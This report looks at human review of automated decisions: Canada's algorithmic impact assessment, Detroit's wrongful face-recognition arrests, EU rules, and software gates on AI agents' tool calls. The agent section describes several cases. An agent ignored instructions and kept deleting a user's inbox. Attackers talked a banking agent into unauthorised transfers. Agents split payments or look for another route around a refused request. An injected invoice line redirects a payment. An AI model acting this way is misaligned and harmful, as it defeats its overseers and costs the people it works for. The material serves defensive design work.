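| **Total risk** | 65 | 169 | 90 |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| Other safeguards | 37 | 67 | 52 |
| **Total mitigation** | 41 | 77 | 58 |

A system is at Level I if its risk score is up to 25% of the maximum, Level II from 26% to 50%, Level III from 51% to 75%, and Level IV above that. The visa system scores 90 out of 169, or 53%, which puts it at Level III.

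Good safeguards can lower the level. If the mitigation score is at least 80% of its maximum (62 points or more), the department deducts 15% from the risk score. The visa system has only 58 mitigation points, so it gets no deduction. With four more, perhaps for better audit trails and wider consultation, its risk score would fall to 76.5, or 45%, and it would drop to Level II, where an officer no longer has to make the final decision. A department that wants full automation therefore has a strong incentive to gain those four points.

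The weighting of the questions can also produce odd results. A system with the highest scores for impact and type of decision, but no points for anything else, would have 60 points and be at Level II. This is unlikely in practice, because a system with such serious effects would normally also score points for using sensitive personal data.

Under the tool's instructions, departments select the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer. This is cautious for questions about safeguards, because the department gets no credit, but it can make a system look safer than it is when the question is about risk.

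Published results include systems at the two lower levels. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* give software that sorts Employment Insurance work a risk score of 30 and a rating of Level I. An immigration system assessed by IRCC (2023), the federal immigration department, scored 52 and reached Level II. An assistant for clearing a backlog of public servants' pay cases also reached Level II, according to PSPC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)*. All three used older versions of the questionnaire, so their scores aren't directly comparable with the score in the visa example.

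### What each level requires

The table below uses the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. It also notes one change from the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a draft of later amendments.

| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
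| Final decision | Software may decide | Software may decide | Human | Human |
| Explanation | General, published | Also individual, with each refusal | Also individual, with each refusal | Also individual, with each refusal |
| Approval to operate | None (draft: assistant deputy minister) | None (draft: assistant deputy minister) | Deputy head | Treasury Board |

An assistant deputy minister is the senior official responsible for a program, and a deputy head runs the whole department. The government amended the Directive on 24 June 2025, partly to strengthen senior officials' accountability, according to its *Progress on AI in government*. The final wording may differ from the draft. According to the Secretariat's current guidance, requirements for expert review and human involvement still increase with the level.

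The experts review the system before launch, not the individual decisions it later helps make. They can come from universities, other public bodies, non-governmental organisations or contractors. The department must publish their review or a plain-language summary. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* also requires them to hold, or be able to obtain, a security clearance.

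The 2023 text requires a human to make the final decision at Levels III and IV, but an officer could meet this requirement by approving whatever the software recommends. The draft also requires people to review recommendations for accuracy and appropriateness and gives them the power to override the system, but it sets no minimum time for the review.

Record-keeping duties apply at every level. Departments must document the system's decisions and keep its data traceable. If they use proprietary software, they must also keep every released version, which should let an auditor rerun the version used in a disputed refusal. The draft adds a duty to record complaints and human overrides and use them to correct problems. A department with those records could calculate how often officers disagree with the software, but it would still need to find out who was right.

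Departments complete the assessment at the start of the design phase and again before launch, when they publish the final results. They must review it on a schedule and whenever the system's functionality or scope changes. Adding safeguards later doesn't lower the impact level unless the department completes a new assessment.

### Approving a system and deciding a case

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making defines an administrative decision as one made by an authorised official under powers from an Act of Parliament or the Crown prerogative. A deputy head who approves visa software, for example, allows the department to use it but does not decide anyone's application.

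At Level III, the visa system therefore needs two authority checks. Before launch, the department checks that the deputy head has approved the system, because an officer's authority doesn't extend to using unapproved software. For each application, it checks that the officer has the legal power to issue or refuse the visa, which the deputy head's approval can't provide.

Both checks can succeed even when the process is unlawful, as in Robodebt. The Directive addresses this risk by requiring departments to consult their lawyers from the concept stage. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat suggests using that advice to confirm that the program has the necessary legal authority, but a department that ignores the advice has still met the duty to consult. The questionnaire also asks whether the project needs new authority, but the score determines which safeguards apply, not whether the project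 is lawful.

### Immigration applications

Canada's immigration department uses software for a task much like the one in the visa example. One published *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* covers "Automated Triage and Positive Eligibility Determinations" for work permit applications made inside Canada. The software can find that an applicant meets the requirements for a permit, but the department has said that its systems neither refuse applications nor recommend refusal. Officers decide the cases the software does not approve, and they check separately whether an applicant is inadmissible, for instance because of a criminal record.

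As in Medicare's pilot, this arrangement protects applicants from a fully automated refusal. It does less to catch wrongful findings of eligibility, because an officer may not check eligibility again. Applicants whom the software does not approve may also wait longer, and an officer who knows that the software did not approve an application may take that as a reason to doubt it.

Applicants may be unable to find out why the software sorted them as it did. According to the IRCC assessment, the department may withhold the software's rules to protect the integrity of the immigration system. Withholding them could make it harder for people to manipulate their applications, but it also means outsiders must rely on the department's own monitoring and the experts it consults.

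### The Federal Court and *Haghshenas*

In *Haghshenas v Canada* (2023), an Iranian applicant challenged the refusal of a work permit to start a business in Canada. The applicant argued that the decision was based on AI in a program called Chinook, and questioned the program's reliability. The Federal Court found that a visa officer had made the decision, although it accepted that AI had helped assemble the input. It upheld the refusal, holding that, regardless of any use of AI, the legal questions were whether the decision was reasonable and the procedure fair.

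The immigration department describes Chinook as a spreadsheet-based tool that displays information from applications and does not use AI. The case therefore provides little guidance on the department's machine-learning models, which sort applications and can find applicants eligible.

The Court's approach works best when an error is visible in the officer's reasons or contradicts the file. Automation bias is harder to detect this way, because an officer can defer to software and still write reasons that look sound. Under the EU Court of Justice's *SCHUFA* ruling on GDPR Article 22, the test is instead how strongly the decision-maker relied on the automated result. A Canadian applicant who could prove that a model had effectively decided a refusal would have a stronger case than Haghshenas. *Haghshenas* does not bind the Federal Court's other judges, though they usually follow one another's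 rulings.

### Evidence on compliance

Departments publish their assessments on the Open Government Portal. The immigration department (IRCC) has published at least eight, covering systems such as passport facial recognition, study permit extensions and emergency visas for Ukrainians. IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* for visitor records came with a summary of an expert review by Shared Services Canada, the government's IT agency.

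Working out how many assessments are missing requires a complete list of the systems that need one, as well as the number published. The government now has a register of its AI systems, but according to the description reproduced by the OECD, it is an early version with only basic content. Officials assembled it from existing sources, including published assessments, access-to-information requests and answers to parliamentary questions, so a system that appears in none of them could be absent. A register of AI would also omit rule-based software that the Directive covers.

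A published assessment may be incomplete. IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2022) for sorting overseas visitor visas acknowledges that its expert review did not cover everything related to the Directive. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*, a consultation paper written before the 2023 amendments, listed expert review, explanations and the timing of publication among the challenges. The officials who run the assessment still call it a work in progress, according to the World Privacy Forum (2024).

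Some systems need no assessment at all. The Directive applies to about 97 federal institutions, but not to the Canada Revenue Agency, which collects taxes, or to the Canadian Armed Forces. It also exempts:

- systems developed or bought before April 2020, unless the department has significantly changed them
- national security systems, although the government encourages departments to comply where they can
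- systems used only for research or testing
- software that only performs calculations or applies clear legal criteria, such as a minimum age.

The last exemption requires care, because a department may think it is automating a simple legal rule when it has added its own interpretation.

Nobody appears to have published how many wrong decisions the Directive has prevented or how much time it adds. The Directive's 2023 text requires departments to publish information on how effectively and efficiently their systems meet program objectives, but it doesn't specifically require either figure. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* estimates that an older version of the questionnaire, with around 80 questions, took at least 35 minutes to complete. This excludes time spent gathering the information, consulting lawyers or arranging an expert review.

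Most of that work delays a system's launch, not individual applications. At Levels III and IV, applicants may also wait for an officer to make a decision that software could have made immediately. A blind audit of a random sample, as with Medicare's refusals, could measure the benefit of that wait.

### British and American tests

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement", and organisations must consider how far profiling contributed to the result. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects, the person generally has a right to information, to make representations, to obtain human intervention and to contest it. Organisations can avoid these duties through real human involvement, but should not be able to do so with a token sign-off. Canada's Directive applies whether or not a human is meaningfully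 involved. US federal agencies follow memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It has one category, "high-impact AI", for systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test these systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them, train their operators, and provide human oversight and a way to appeal. An agency's chief AI officer can waive requirements in writing. The memorandum excludes software that only follows rules written by people, but Canada's Directive covers such software if it assists or replaces an official's judgment.

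## Police use of face-recognition matches

Police use face-recognition software, a form of AI, to suggest who an unknown person in a photograph or video might be. Officers, prosecutors and judges can review the suggestion before an arrest. In Detroit, several reviews did not prevent the arrests of two innocent people, Robert Williams in 2020 and Porcha Woodruff in 2023.

### How a search produces a suspect

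Michael King, a computer scientist who gave evidence for Williams, explains in *Expert Witness Report by Dr. Michael C King* (2023) that the software converts the face in the police image into a mathematical description and compares it with one for each photo in a database. Each comparison produces a similarity score, and the software lists the photos with the highest scores first. The score measures resemblance, not the probability that two photos show the same person. Some systems list a fixed number of photos however low the scores are, so a search for someone who isn't in the database still produces a full list of other people.

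An examiner then compares the listed photos with the police image by eye and may choose one person as an investigative lead. To identify that person as the culprit, police need evidence that doesn't depend on the resemblance.

A larger database is more likely to contain the culprit, but it also contains more people who look like the culprit. Suppose one stranger in a million resembles the culprit closely enough to convince an examiner.

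| People in the database | Expected lookalikes | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.1 | About 10% |
| 10 million | 10 | Over 99.9% |

If the culprit is in the larger database, the examiner sees about 11 convincing faces, one of which is the culprit's. If the culprit is not in the database, the examiner still sees about ten convincing faces, all of other people.

A blurred image makes this worse because it has fewer details to rule people out. Some groups also face a higher risk. King cites US government tests in which false-match rates often varied between demographic groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. Ten times as many false matches would mean about 100 lookalikes in the larger database. The three people known to have been wrongfully arrested in Detroit after a face-recognition search were all Black, according to the ACLU of Michigan, part of the civil-rights group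 that represented Williams.

### Robert Williams

In October 2018, a man stole five watches from a Shinola shop in Detroit. The security video was poorly lit, and a baseball cap hid part of his face. Five months later, Detroit police sent three stills to the Michigan State Police, who searched a database of about 49 million driving-licence photos, mug shots and other images.

The search results were inconsistent. King reports that two algorithms each returned 243 candidates. A photo from Williams's expired driving licence was ninth on one list, but none of his photos appeared on the other. Neither algorithm returned his current licence photo, which was also in the database. A separate search of the FBI's database found no candidates.

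The state police examiner chose Williams. She rated the still "poor" and recorded that features including the hairline, ears, eyebrows and jawline were obstructed or not visible. A supervisor approved her choice four minutes after receiving it. The report sent to Detroit warned in capital letters that it was not a positive identification and did not justify an arrest.

The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023), filed on Williams's behalf, makes the following allegations about what happened next. Detroit later settled without admitting liability. A salesperson had spoken to the thief face to face for about 25 seconds, but the detective, Donald Bussa, did not manage to show a line-up to anyone who had been in the shop. Instead, he showed six photos to a security contractor who had only watched the video. Another detective had already told her that the software had found a match. She compared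 the photos with a still from the video and picked Williams.

The police also had a number plate from other thefts that Bussa thought the same man had committed, and nothing connected it to Williams. Bussa did not check where Williams had been during the theft. According to the complaint, Williams was driving home from work outside Detroit.

A sergeant, a prosecutor and a magistrate approved the warrant request, in that order. The sergeant worked in the timekeeping department, had no investigative experience, and signed because none of Bussa's supervisors was in the office. Bussa did not send the video to the prosecutor or the magistrate, and his request did not disclose that the witness had never seen the thief in person. The prosecutor and magistrate had the authority to decide, but they could not check the request against facts it left out.

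Police arrested Williams outside his home in January 2020, in front of his wife and daughters, and held him for about 30 hours. Four days after the arrest, the detective concluded that Williams was not the man in the video, though police could have compared them months earlier.

### Porcha Woodruff

*Order Granting Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, 2025) describes how a similar sequence led to Woodruff's arrest. In January 2023, a man told Detroit police that he had been carjacked at gunpoint after spending several hours with a woman he had just met. Detective LaShauntia Oliver found petrol-station video of a woman returning his stolen phone and requested a search using stills from the footage. The image was not high-definition, and a hat covered the woman's forehead and eyebrows.

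The search returned 73 candidates. An examiner chose Woodruff from them, a colleague reviewed the choice and a manager confirmed it. The court found no evidence of how the examiner had eliminated the other 72, so the match also failed the traceability check.

The next day, the victim picked Woodruff from a photo line-up that used her 2015 mug shot. The day after that, Oliver requested an arrest warrant, relying on the victim's choice and Woodruff's criminal history. A police captain, a prosecutor and a magistrate approved it.

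The police already had two facts that should have raised doubts. A man they had caught driving the stolen car had recognised the woman in an image as "Trinidad" and said he was Facebook friends with her. Woodruff's criminal record listed a tattoo on her upper right arm, and Oliver had seen none in the video. A visit to Woodruff's home would also have shown that she was eight months pregnant, which the woman in the video was not.

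Police arrested Woodruff on 16 February, two weeks after the search. Oliver saw immediately that Woodruff was the wrong woman, but believed she could not disregard a valid warrant. She phoned the prosecutor's office but couldn't reach anyone, and a magistrate told her that only a prosecutor or a judge could dismiss the warrant. Woodruff was released on bail that evening and went to hospital, where she was treated for contractions that had begun in detention. The charges were not dropped until 7 March, 19 days after the detective knew they were wrong, although the warrant had been requested only two days after the search.

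In August 2025, Judge Judith Levy dismissed Woodruff's remaining claims against Oliver. She called the arrest troubling but found no evidence that Oliver had knowingly or recklessly misled the magistrate. In her view, the missing tattoo was not decisive because it could have been small, faded or out of sight. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that Woodruff's lawyer planned to appeal.

Levy did not decide whether a match and a line-up are enough for an arrest, because Woodruff's lawyer declined to adopt the ACLU's argument that they are not.

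### Why the line-up added so little

Woodruff was in the line-up because she resembled the woman in the video, so the victim's identification was not independent of the software match Oliver already had. A victim who remembers the culprit's face is likely to choose the most similar person in the line-up, guilty or not. If the other five photos show people who fit only a general description, the software's candidate will stand out.

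James White, then Detroit's police chief, acknowledged in August 2023 that a line-up could be tainted in this way. The problem was worse in Williams's case because the contractor was comparing his face with the same video that had produced the match.

The evidence used to check a match must be independent of the suspect's appearance and able to contradict the match. For example, phone records might have placed Williams outside Detroit, or fingerprints from the shop might have belonged to someone else.

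### Detroit's 2024 settlement

Detroit paid Williams $300,000, according to ABC News' *Detroit paying $300,000 to man wrongly accused of theft*, and agreed to new rules. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024) includes the full text of the settlement and lets the court enforce it until June 2028.

| Stage | Main requirements |
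|---|---|
| Search | A still image of adequate quality, and an investigation into a serious violent crime or home invasion |
| Lead | Agreement from a second examiner and a supervisor |
| Line-up | Independent, reliable evidence against the suspect; a witness who saw the culprit in person; an officer who doesn't know which photo shows the suspect |
| Arrest or warrant request | Further independent, reliable evidence besides the match and the line-up; written approval from two commanding officers |

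The officer running the line-up must not tell the witness about the face-recognition search. Police must record the session on video where possible, and the witness must state how confident they are.

Detectives must attach the face-recognition report to any warrant request naming the person it identified. The report must show the original image and any edits, and list flaws such as poor light or a hidden forehead. It must also give the date of the matching photo and the number and dates of other photos of that person in the database. In Williams's case, this would have revealed the newer licence photo, and a prosecutor could have asked why the software had not returned it. The standard form doesn't require the similarity score or the person's position on the list of matches.

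If prosecutors bring charges, the detective must send them the report. Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024) adds that police and prosecutors must tell defence lawyers when face recognition was used as evidence. The department must log every search and keep the records for at least a year.

These rules would have stopped the Williams case at the first stage, because shoplifting does not qualify for a search. Woodruff's case would have passed the first stage, because carjacking is a form of robbery, and the second, because three people had already approved the match. The requirement for other evidence before a line-up should have stopped it.

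That requirement is only as strong as the evidence police accept. The rules list phone data, DNA, a timeline of events and "eyewitness testimony" as examples, but a second witness who picks the same face could be making the same mistake as the first.

### Results since the settlement

The settlement also required Detroit to audit arrests and warrants that followed face-recognition leads between February 2017 and August 2023, and to notify prosecutors of any that lacked independent evidence. It did not require the department to publish the findings. The police must give their civilian oversight board weekly figures on searches and leads, and a yearly evaluation of the technology. The weekly figures do not show how often the leads are wrong.

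In a February 2025 lawsuit, a woman named Crutchfield claimed that Detroit police had wrongly arrested her because of face recognition. Michigan Public (2025) reports that an assistant police chief denied that officers had used it and said a number plate had led them to her. A complete search log could show whether anyone had searched for her face, but not whether the arrest was justified.

Police in other cities continued to make the mistake that Detroit had tried to prevent. *The New York Times* reported in August 2025 that New York police had arrested Trevis Williams after a face-recognition search and a photo line-up. Williams was about eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man the victim had described. His phone records placed him miles away, and prosecutors dropped the case.

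Printed warnings have done little to prevent such arrests. According to the ACLU of Maryland, police in most known cases had received a warning that the match was not a positive identification. The warning is like a soft stop because a detective can read it and proceed anyway. Detroit's requirement that two commanders approve is closer to a hard stop.

### What police gain from the software

Face recognition can give detectives a name when they have only a picture. New York's police department says in its public guidance on the technology that it received 9,850 search requests in 2019 and found 2,510 possible matches, including in 68 murders and 66 rapes. About one request in four produced a possible match. The figures don't show how many of the matches were right, or how many cases detectives would have solved anyway.

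Police leaders in Detroit have defended face recognition as a source of leads while accepting that it cannot identify a culprit. James Craig, White's predecessor, estimated that it would misidentify people 96% of the time if officers used it alone, according to Williams's complaint. That estimate is consistent with the long lists of candidates the software returns, but it was not a measured error rate. After Woodruff sued, White said police needed independent evidence that a suspect had the means, ability and opportunity to commit the crime.

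Requiring such evidence delays some arrests of guilty people, and a violent suspect may commit another crime in the meantime. But in the two Detroit cases, police could have checked without delaying the arrests. Ten months passed between Williams's match and his arrest, and two weeks between Woodruff's match and hers.

### The EU's two-person rule

Under Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act, at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately confirm a match from remote biometric identification, such as a face-recognition search, before anyone acts on it. According to the Act's preamble, one of them can be the person who ran the search, and it could be enough for the system to log both confirmations automatically.

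Police may not have to follow the two-person requirement, because EU or national law can waive it for law enforcement as disproportionate. The waiver covers only that requirement, so police must still assign oversight to competent people under Article 26.

Article 26 also requires police who search recorded images for a particular suspect or convicted person to get authorisation from a court or a similar authority, either beforehand or within 48 hours. They don't need it for the first identification of a potential suspect based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to the crime. This exception would probably cover searches like those in Detroit. Police must record each use in the police file and report on their use every year.

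The Article also prohibits police from basing a decision that legally harms someone solely on the system's output. This resembles Detroit's rule, but a police force could argue that a match and a line-up together are more than the system's output alone. Under Detroit's rule, that combination is explicitly not enough.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed the duties for high-risk systems, as *The National Law Review* reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The new date is 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, including remote biometric identification, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as machinery.

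### Whether reviewers correct the software

Experiments suggest that people are poor at choosing the right face from a list of lookalikes. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) tested people on lists generated by a system that screens passport applications. Participants made errors on more than half of the lists for adult faces. Passport officers who used the system daily did no better than students, but specially trained examiners did 20 percentage points better. Training and selection therefore seem to matter more than practice.

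Reviewers also struggle when the software gives them a single answer. In *Simulated automated facial recognition systems as decision-aids in forensic face matching tasks* (Carragher and Hancock, 2023), people judged whether two photos showed the same person after seeing the verdict of a simulated system that was more than 90% accurate. The verdict improved their judgments, but they still did worse than the system alone. They often failed to correct its errors, even on pairs that people normally found easy, and they overruled many of its correct answers.

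Such errors can occur without special trust in machines. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, told volunteers that either a computer or a person had already judged whether two faces matched. The earlier judgment influenced the volunteers about equally whether it came from the computer or the person. They could still tell faces apart as well as before, but became more willing to call a pair a match if the earlier judgment had done so. A second police examiner who sees a colleague's approval is therefore likely to be influenced by it much as the first examiner was by the software.

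A second reviewer can catch far fewer false matches when both reviewers tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each reviewer wrongly confirms 200 of every 1,000 false matches. If their errors are unrelated, both will confirm the same false match about 40 times. But suppose 100 of the false matches are such close lookalikes that anyone would accept them, and each reviewer independently confirms one in nine of the other 900. Both will then confirm about 111 false matches, even if neither knows the other's answer. If the second reviewer copies the first, both will confirm all 200.

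Hiding the first reviewer's answer stops the second from copying it, as when a doctor and an AI each assess a patient before seeing the other's diagnosis. A lookalike can still fool both reviewers, because they are comparing the same two faces. The second person would be more useful checking where the suspect was at the time of the crime.

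## Software gates for actions proposed by AI agents

An AI agent can carry out what it recommends. With access to a company's accounts, it can read an invoice, conclude that the company owes the money and send the payment. It acts through tool calls, which are structured requests to other software, such as an instruction to pay a certain amount to a certain account. A review gate therefore has to intercept the call before the payment, refund, purchase or account change takes effect.

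Telling an agent to ask before it acts is not enough. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who instructed an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to. A software gate between an agent and a payment system can block a call even when the model fails to follow its instructions.

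### One supplier payment

In this invented example, a company orders 200 chairs at $46 each. The supplier sends an invoice for $9,200, and the company's agent proposes to pay it. The gate compares the invoice with the order and the warehouse's delivery record. The invoice matches the order, but the delivery record shows only 180 chairs. The company owes $8,280 so far, so the gate refuses the payment and returns the reason.

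The agent then proposes to pay $8,280. This amount matches the records, but the agent may pay no more than $5,000 without approval. The gate confirms that a purchasing manager may approve up to $25,000 and did not place the order herself, then sends her the request.

Her approval has to cover one exact payment of $8,280 to the account in the supplier file for this invoice. If she approved only "the chair invoice", the agent could later send a different amount or use a different account, and the gate would still find an approval on file. To prevent this, the gate can compute a hash, a short code that changes if any of the payment's details change, and store it with the approval. The gate then recomputes the hash from the actual tool call and compares the two. It also marks the approval as used, so that an agent retrying after a network error can't pay twice.

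| Proposed payment | Result |
|---|---|
| $9,200 to the account on file | Refuse: 20 chairs are missing |
| $8,280 to the account on file, without approval | Escalate to the manager |
| $8,280 to the account on file, with her approval | Allow |
| $8,280 to a new account, with the same approval | Refuse: she approved a different account |
| $8,280 to the account on file, a second time | Refuse: the approval is used up |

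For each result, the gate stores the invoice, the order and delivery record as they stood, the version of the rules, the manager's identity and the final tool call. An auditor can then reconstruct the payment without relying on the agent's account of it.

### A payment gate under attack

*Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes a working gate that performs some of these checks. Each agent has a signed list of the actions it may take and their limits, such as $5,000 per transaction. When the agent requests a refund, for example, fixed rules check the amount, the currency and the reason code. The gate denies the request if any check fails or the authorisation service is unavailable. The design also lets the gate escalate a request to a person, but the reference version does not yet do so.

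To test the gate, Uchibeke's company invited people to talk an AI banking agent into making unauthorised transfers and offered $5,000 for defeating the strictest rules. Under permissive rules, 588 of 788 attempts succeeded (74.6%). None of the 879 attempts under the strictest rules succeeded, although participants in several sessions had convinced the model that a transfer was legitimate.

However, the strictest rules gave the agent no permitted actions and a limit of $0, so no payment could have passed. The test shows that persuading the model did not defeat the gate, but not that the gate can tell good payments from bad ones, because a gate that refuses everything also blocks every bad payment. Uchibeke reports no false-alarm rate. The median delay was only 53 milliseconds per check, excluding the request's travel time to and from the server.

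The gate also checks each tool call separately, so an agent could stay under a $5,000 limit by paying the $8,280 in two parts. This could happen without an attacker. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that agents look for another route when a gate refuses a request. Uchibeke plans to add running totals, and in the chair example, a running total for each invoice would expose the split.

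### Right-to-Act and weighted scores

*The Pre-Action Legitimacy Gap in AI Systems* (Lavi, 2026) formally defines Right-to-Act, a proposed rule for deciding whether an AI system's decision may go ahead. A decision has a list of required conditions, C₁ to Cₙ, each equal to 1 if it holds and 0 if it fails. The rule allows the decision only if every condition equals 1. It is non-compensatory, meaning that meeting one condition can't make up for failing another.

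Many existing systems instead add up weighted scores and approve any action whose total is above a cut-off. Suppose a fraudster's email has led the agent to propose sending the payment for the chairs to a new bank account, and the company's gate uses a cut-off of 75%.

| Condition | Weight | Score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse received the goods | 30% | 1 | 30% |
| Amount matches the order | 30% | 1 | 30% |
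| Approver has the mandate | 20% | 1 | 20% |
| Account matches the supplier file | 20% | 0 | 0% |
| Total | 100% | | 80% |

The weighted gate approves the payment, and the fraudster receives the money. Right-to-Act stops it because one condition failed.

Lavi constructs a case of this kind to prove that the two methods are not equivalent. The proof assumes that the other conditions can reach the cut-off on their own. The company could prevent that here by raising the cut-off above 80%, since a payment that fails any condition loses at least 20 points. Lavi replies that a scoring system adjusted this way has become a set of hard constraints. If conditions can also receive partial scores, a company with a cut-off that high would refuse payments with several minor shortfalls.

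The all-conditions rule can also stop correct actions, because every added condition can fail by mistake. If each condition wrongly fails for 2% of correct payments, independently of the others, a gate with four conditions stops 7.8% of correct payments and a gate with ten stops 18.3%. Lavi softens the effect by letting a failed condition lead to a delay, a request for information or escalation instead of an outright refusal.

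Right-to-Act is only a design. Lavi illustrates it with a hypothetical proposal to disable a platform user's account immediately, based on repeated automated flags, a high confidence score and earlier suspicious activity. Nobody has verified the context, and the flags could come from a compromised device or a coordinated campaign of false reports. A system that acts on a weighted score would disable the account, while Right-to-Act would send the case for further review.

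Uchibeke's gate already denies a request if any one rule fails, so requiring every condition to pass is not new. Lavi mainly argues for adding conditions beyond permission, such as sufficient context and proportionality. But these are much harder to reduce to a yes-or-no check than an account number is, and Lavi doesn't explain how to do it.

### Certificates from independent parties

A gate also needs trustworthy facts to apply its rules to. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) proposes a model called institutional attestation, based on how institutions control doctors and financial officers. Institutions require a valid licence and a verified patient record before a doctor can prescribe a controlled drug, but they don't monitor her thoughts. Under this model, an agent can plan freely but can't carry out a high-risk action itself.

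Applied to the chairs, the process would work like this:

1. The agent declares the payment it wants to make. The gate issues a random identifier for that payment and lists the facts it needs.
2. The agent asks the warehouse system to certify the delivery, the purchasing system to certify the order, and the finance system to certify the manager's approval. Each one signs its answer with its own cryptographic key, together with the identifier and an expiry time.
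3. The agent delivers the signed answers to the gate, which checks the signatures, identifiers and expiry times and confirms that no answer is missing.
4. The gate applies a fixed policy to the certified facts. If the policy permits the payment, the gate either makes it or gives the agent a narrow permission to do so. It records the decision in a log that reveals later tampering.

The agent carries the evidence but can't forge it, because it doesn't have the keys. The identifier stops the agent from reusing last month's delivery certificate. For payments, the gate would also have to tie the identifier to the exact payee and amount, or the agent could declare one payment and make another.

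The paper's examples are prescribing and software releases. An agent could release new software only if separate systems certified that tests had passed and covered at least 80% of the code, that two reviewers had approved it with no unresolved comments, and that a scan had found no serious vulnerabilities.

A fact can change after a system certifies it. For example, a supplier might report a stolen bank login an hour after the finance system has confirmed its account. Certifications that expire quickly reduce the risk of acting on outdated facts but require more checking. Chang (2026), in *TRW*, measured a similar trade-off in a simulated flood rescue. Rechecking whenever new evidence might change a decision led to fewer actions on outdated information than the best fixed schedule, but the system also completed fewer of the opportunities it had.

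Salfeld-Nebgen built a proof of concept but reports no catch rate, false-alarm rate or delay. Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges that collecting several certificates takes time and engineering work, which may be excessive for routine actions.

### Checking the agent's stated reason

Agents often attach an explanation to a request, such as "paying the balance due for the delivered chairs". A manager may find the explanation convincing even if the payment doesn't match the balance due. *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) treats the explanation as a set of claims to check. The agent fills in a form stating the purpose, the tool, the expected effect, the risk and any untrusted material involved. The gate compares these claims with the actual tool call and with records that the agent doesn't control.

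For amounts, the rule is:

actual payment ≤ claimed amount ≤ authorised amount

Suppose the company has authorised $8,280. If the agent claims $8,280 but its tool call would send $9,200, the gate refuses because the two amounts differ. If the agent claims $9,200 and its tool call would send that amount, the gate refuses because it doesn't match the authorised amount. A claim that matches the records gives the agent no extra authority, so an explanation can only make the gate stricter.

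Zhu and Wang have reason to be cautious about models' explanations. They cite research in which models' stated reasoning left out features of the prompt that had influenced the answer, or differed from the process that produced it. This research shows that stated reasons can be unfaithful, but not how often an agent handling payments would give a false one.

Anthropic found a related problem when it built an automated reviewer for Claude Code, its programming agent. According to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the reviewer performed worse on a test set of overreaching actions when it could also read the agent's messages and tool output. Anthropic suspects that the agent's framing influenced the reviewer's judgment, so the reviewer now sees only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls.

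A gate can check a payment without establishing why the agent proposed it. Suppose an invoice contains a hidden line telling the agent to use a new bank account, and the agent explains only that the supplier has updated its details. Comparing the account with the supplier file reveals the mismatch, whether or not the agent mentions the hidden line. The true cause matters more to whoever investigates afterwards and has to prevent similar incidents.

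Zhu and Wang tested their gate on 136 scenarios they wrote themselves, 96 of which contained a clear contradiction. They compared it with three simpler gates.

| What the gate required | Contradictory actions allowed, of 96 |
|---|---|
| Any explanation | 60 |
| An explanation with all the required fields | 55 |
| Claims that match the tool call | 35 |
| Claims that match the tool call and outside records | 0 |

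The full gate also handled all eight legitimate scenarios as intended, allowing five and sending three to a person because of risk or policy. But Zhu and Wang derived the expected results from the same rules that the gate applies. They describe the test as evidence that the software conforms to its specification, not of how it would perform in use. In a separate test on a single computer, 95% of checks took less than a third of a millisecond.

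Getting models to fill in the form correctly was harder. Four models made 96 first attempts, and 71 led to the expected result. The weakest model produced a valid form in only 2 of 24 attempts. Feedback didn't reliably help, since eight attempts went from right to wrong afterwards and only three went from wrong to right. None of these failures let through an action that the gate should have refused, but in a real company they would delay legitimate payments.

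### How often people approve agents' requests

Many agents use a simpler gate, a prompt that asks the user to approve each action. Most field data comes from programming agents. Anthropic's earlier article reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of these prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that the figure was 97% by August 2026.

People may be right to approve most commands, because most are harmless. To find out whether people would notice a dangerous one, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study, and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less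 careful than usual.

Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented before starting work, compared with 3% of individual actions. People may read a plan more closely because it appears less often and describes a whole task. They may also reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach.

Uninformative approval prompts also weaken user review. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and finds that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of the reports, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. These prompts show a command rather than its effect, so a request to run a setup script looks routine whatever the script contains. A payment prompt should show the payee, account and amount instead of the name of a payment job.

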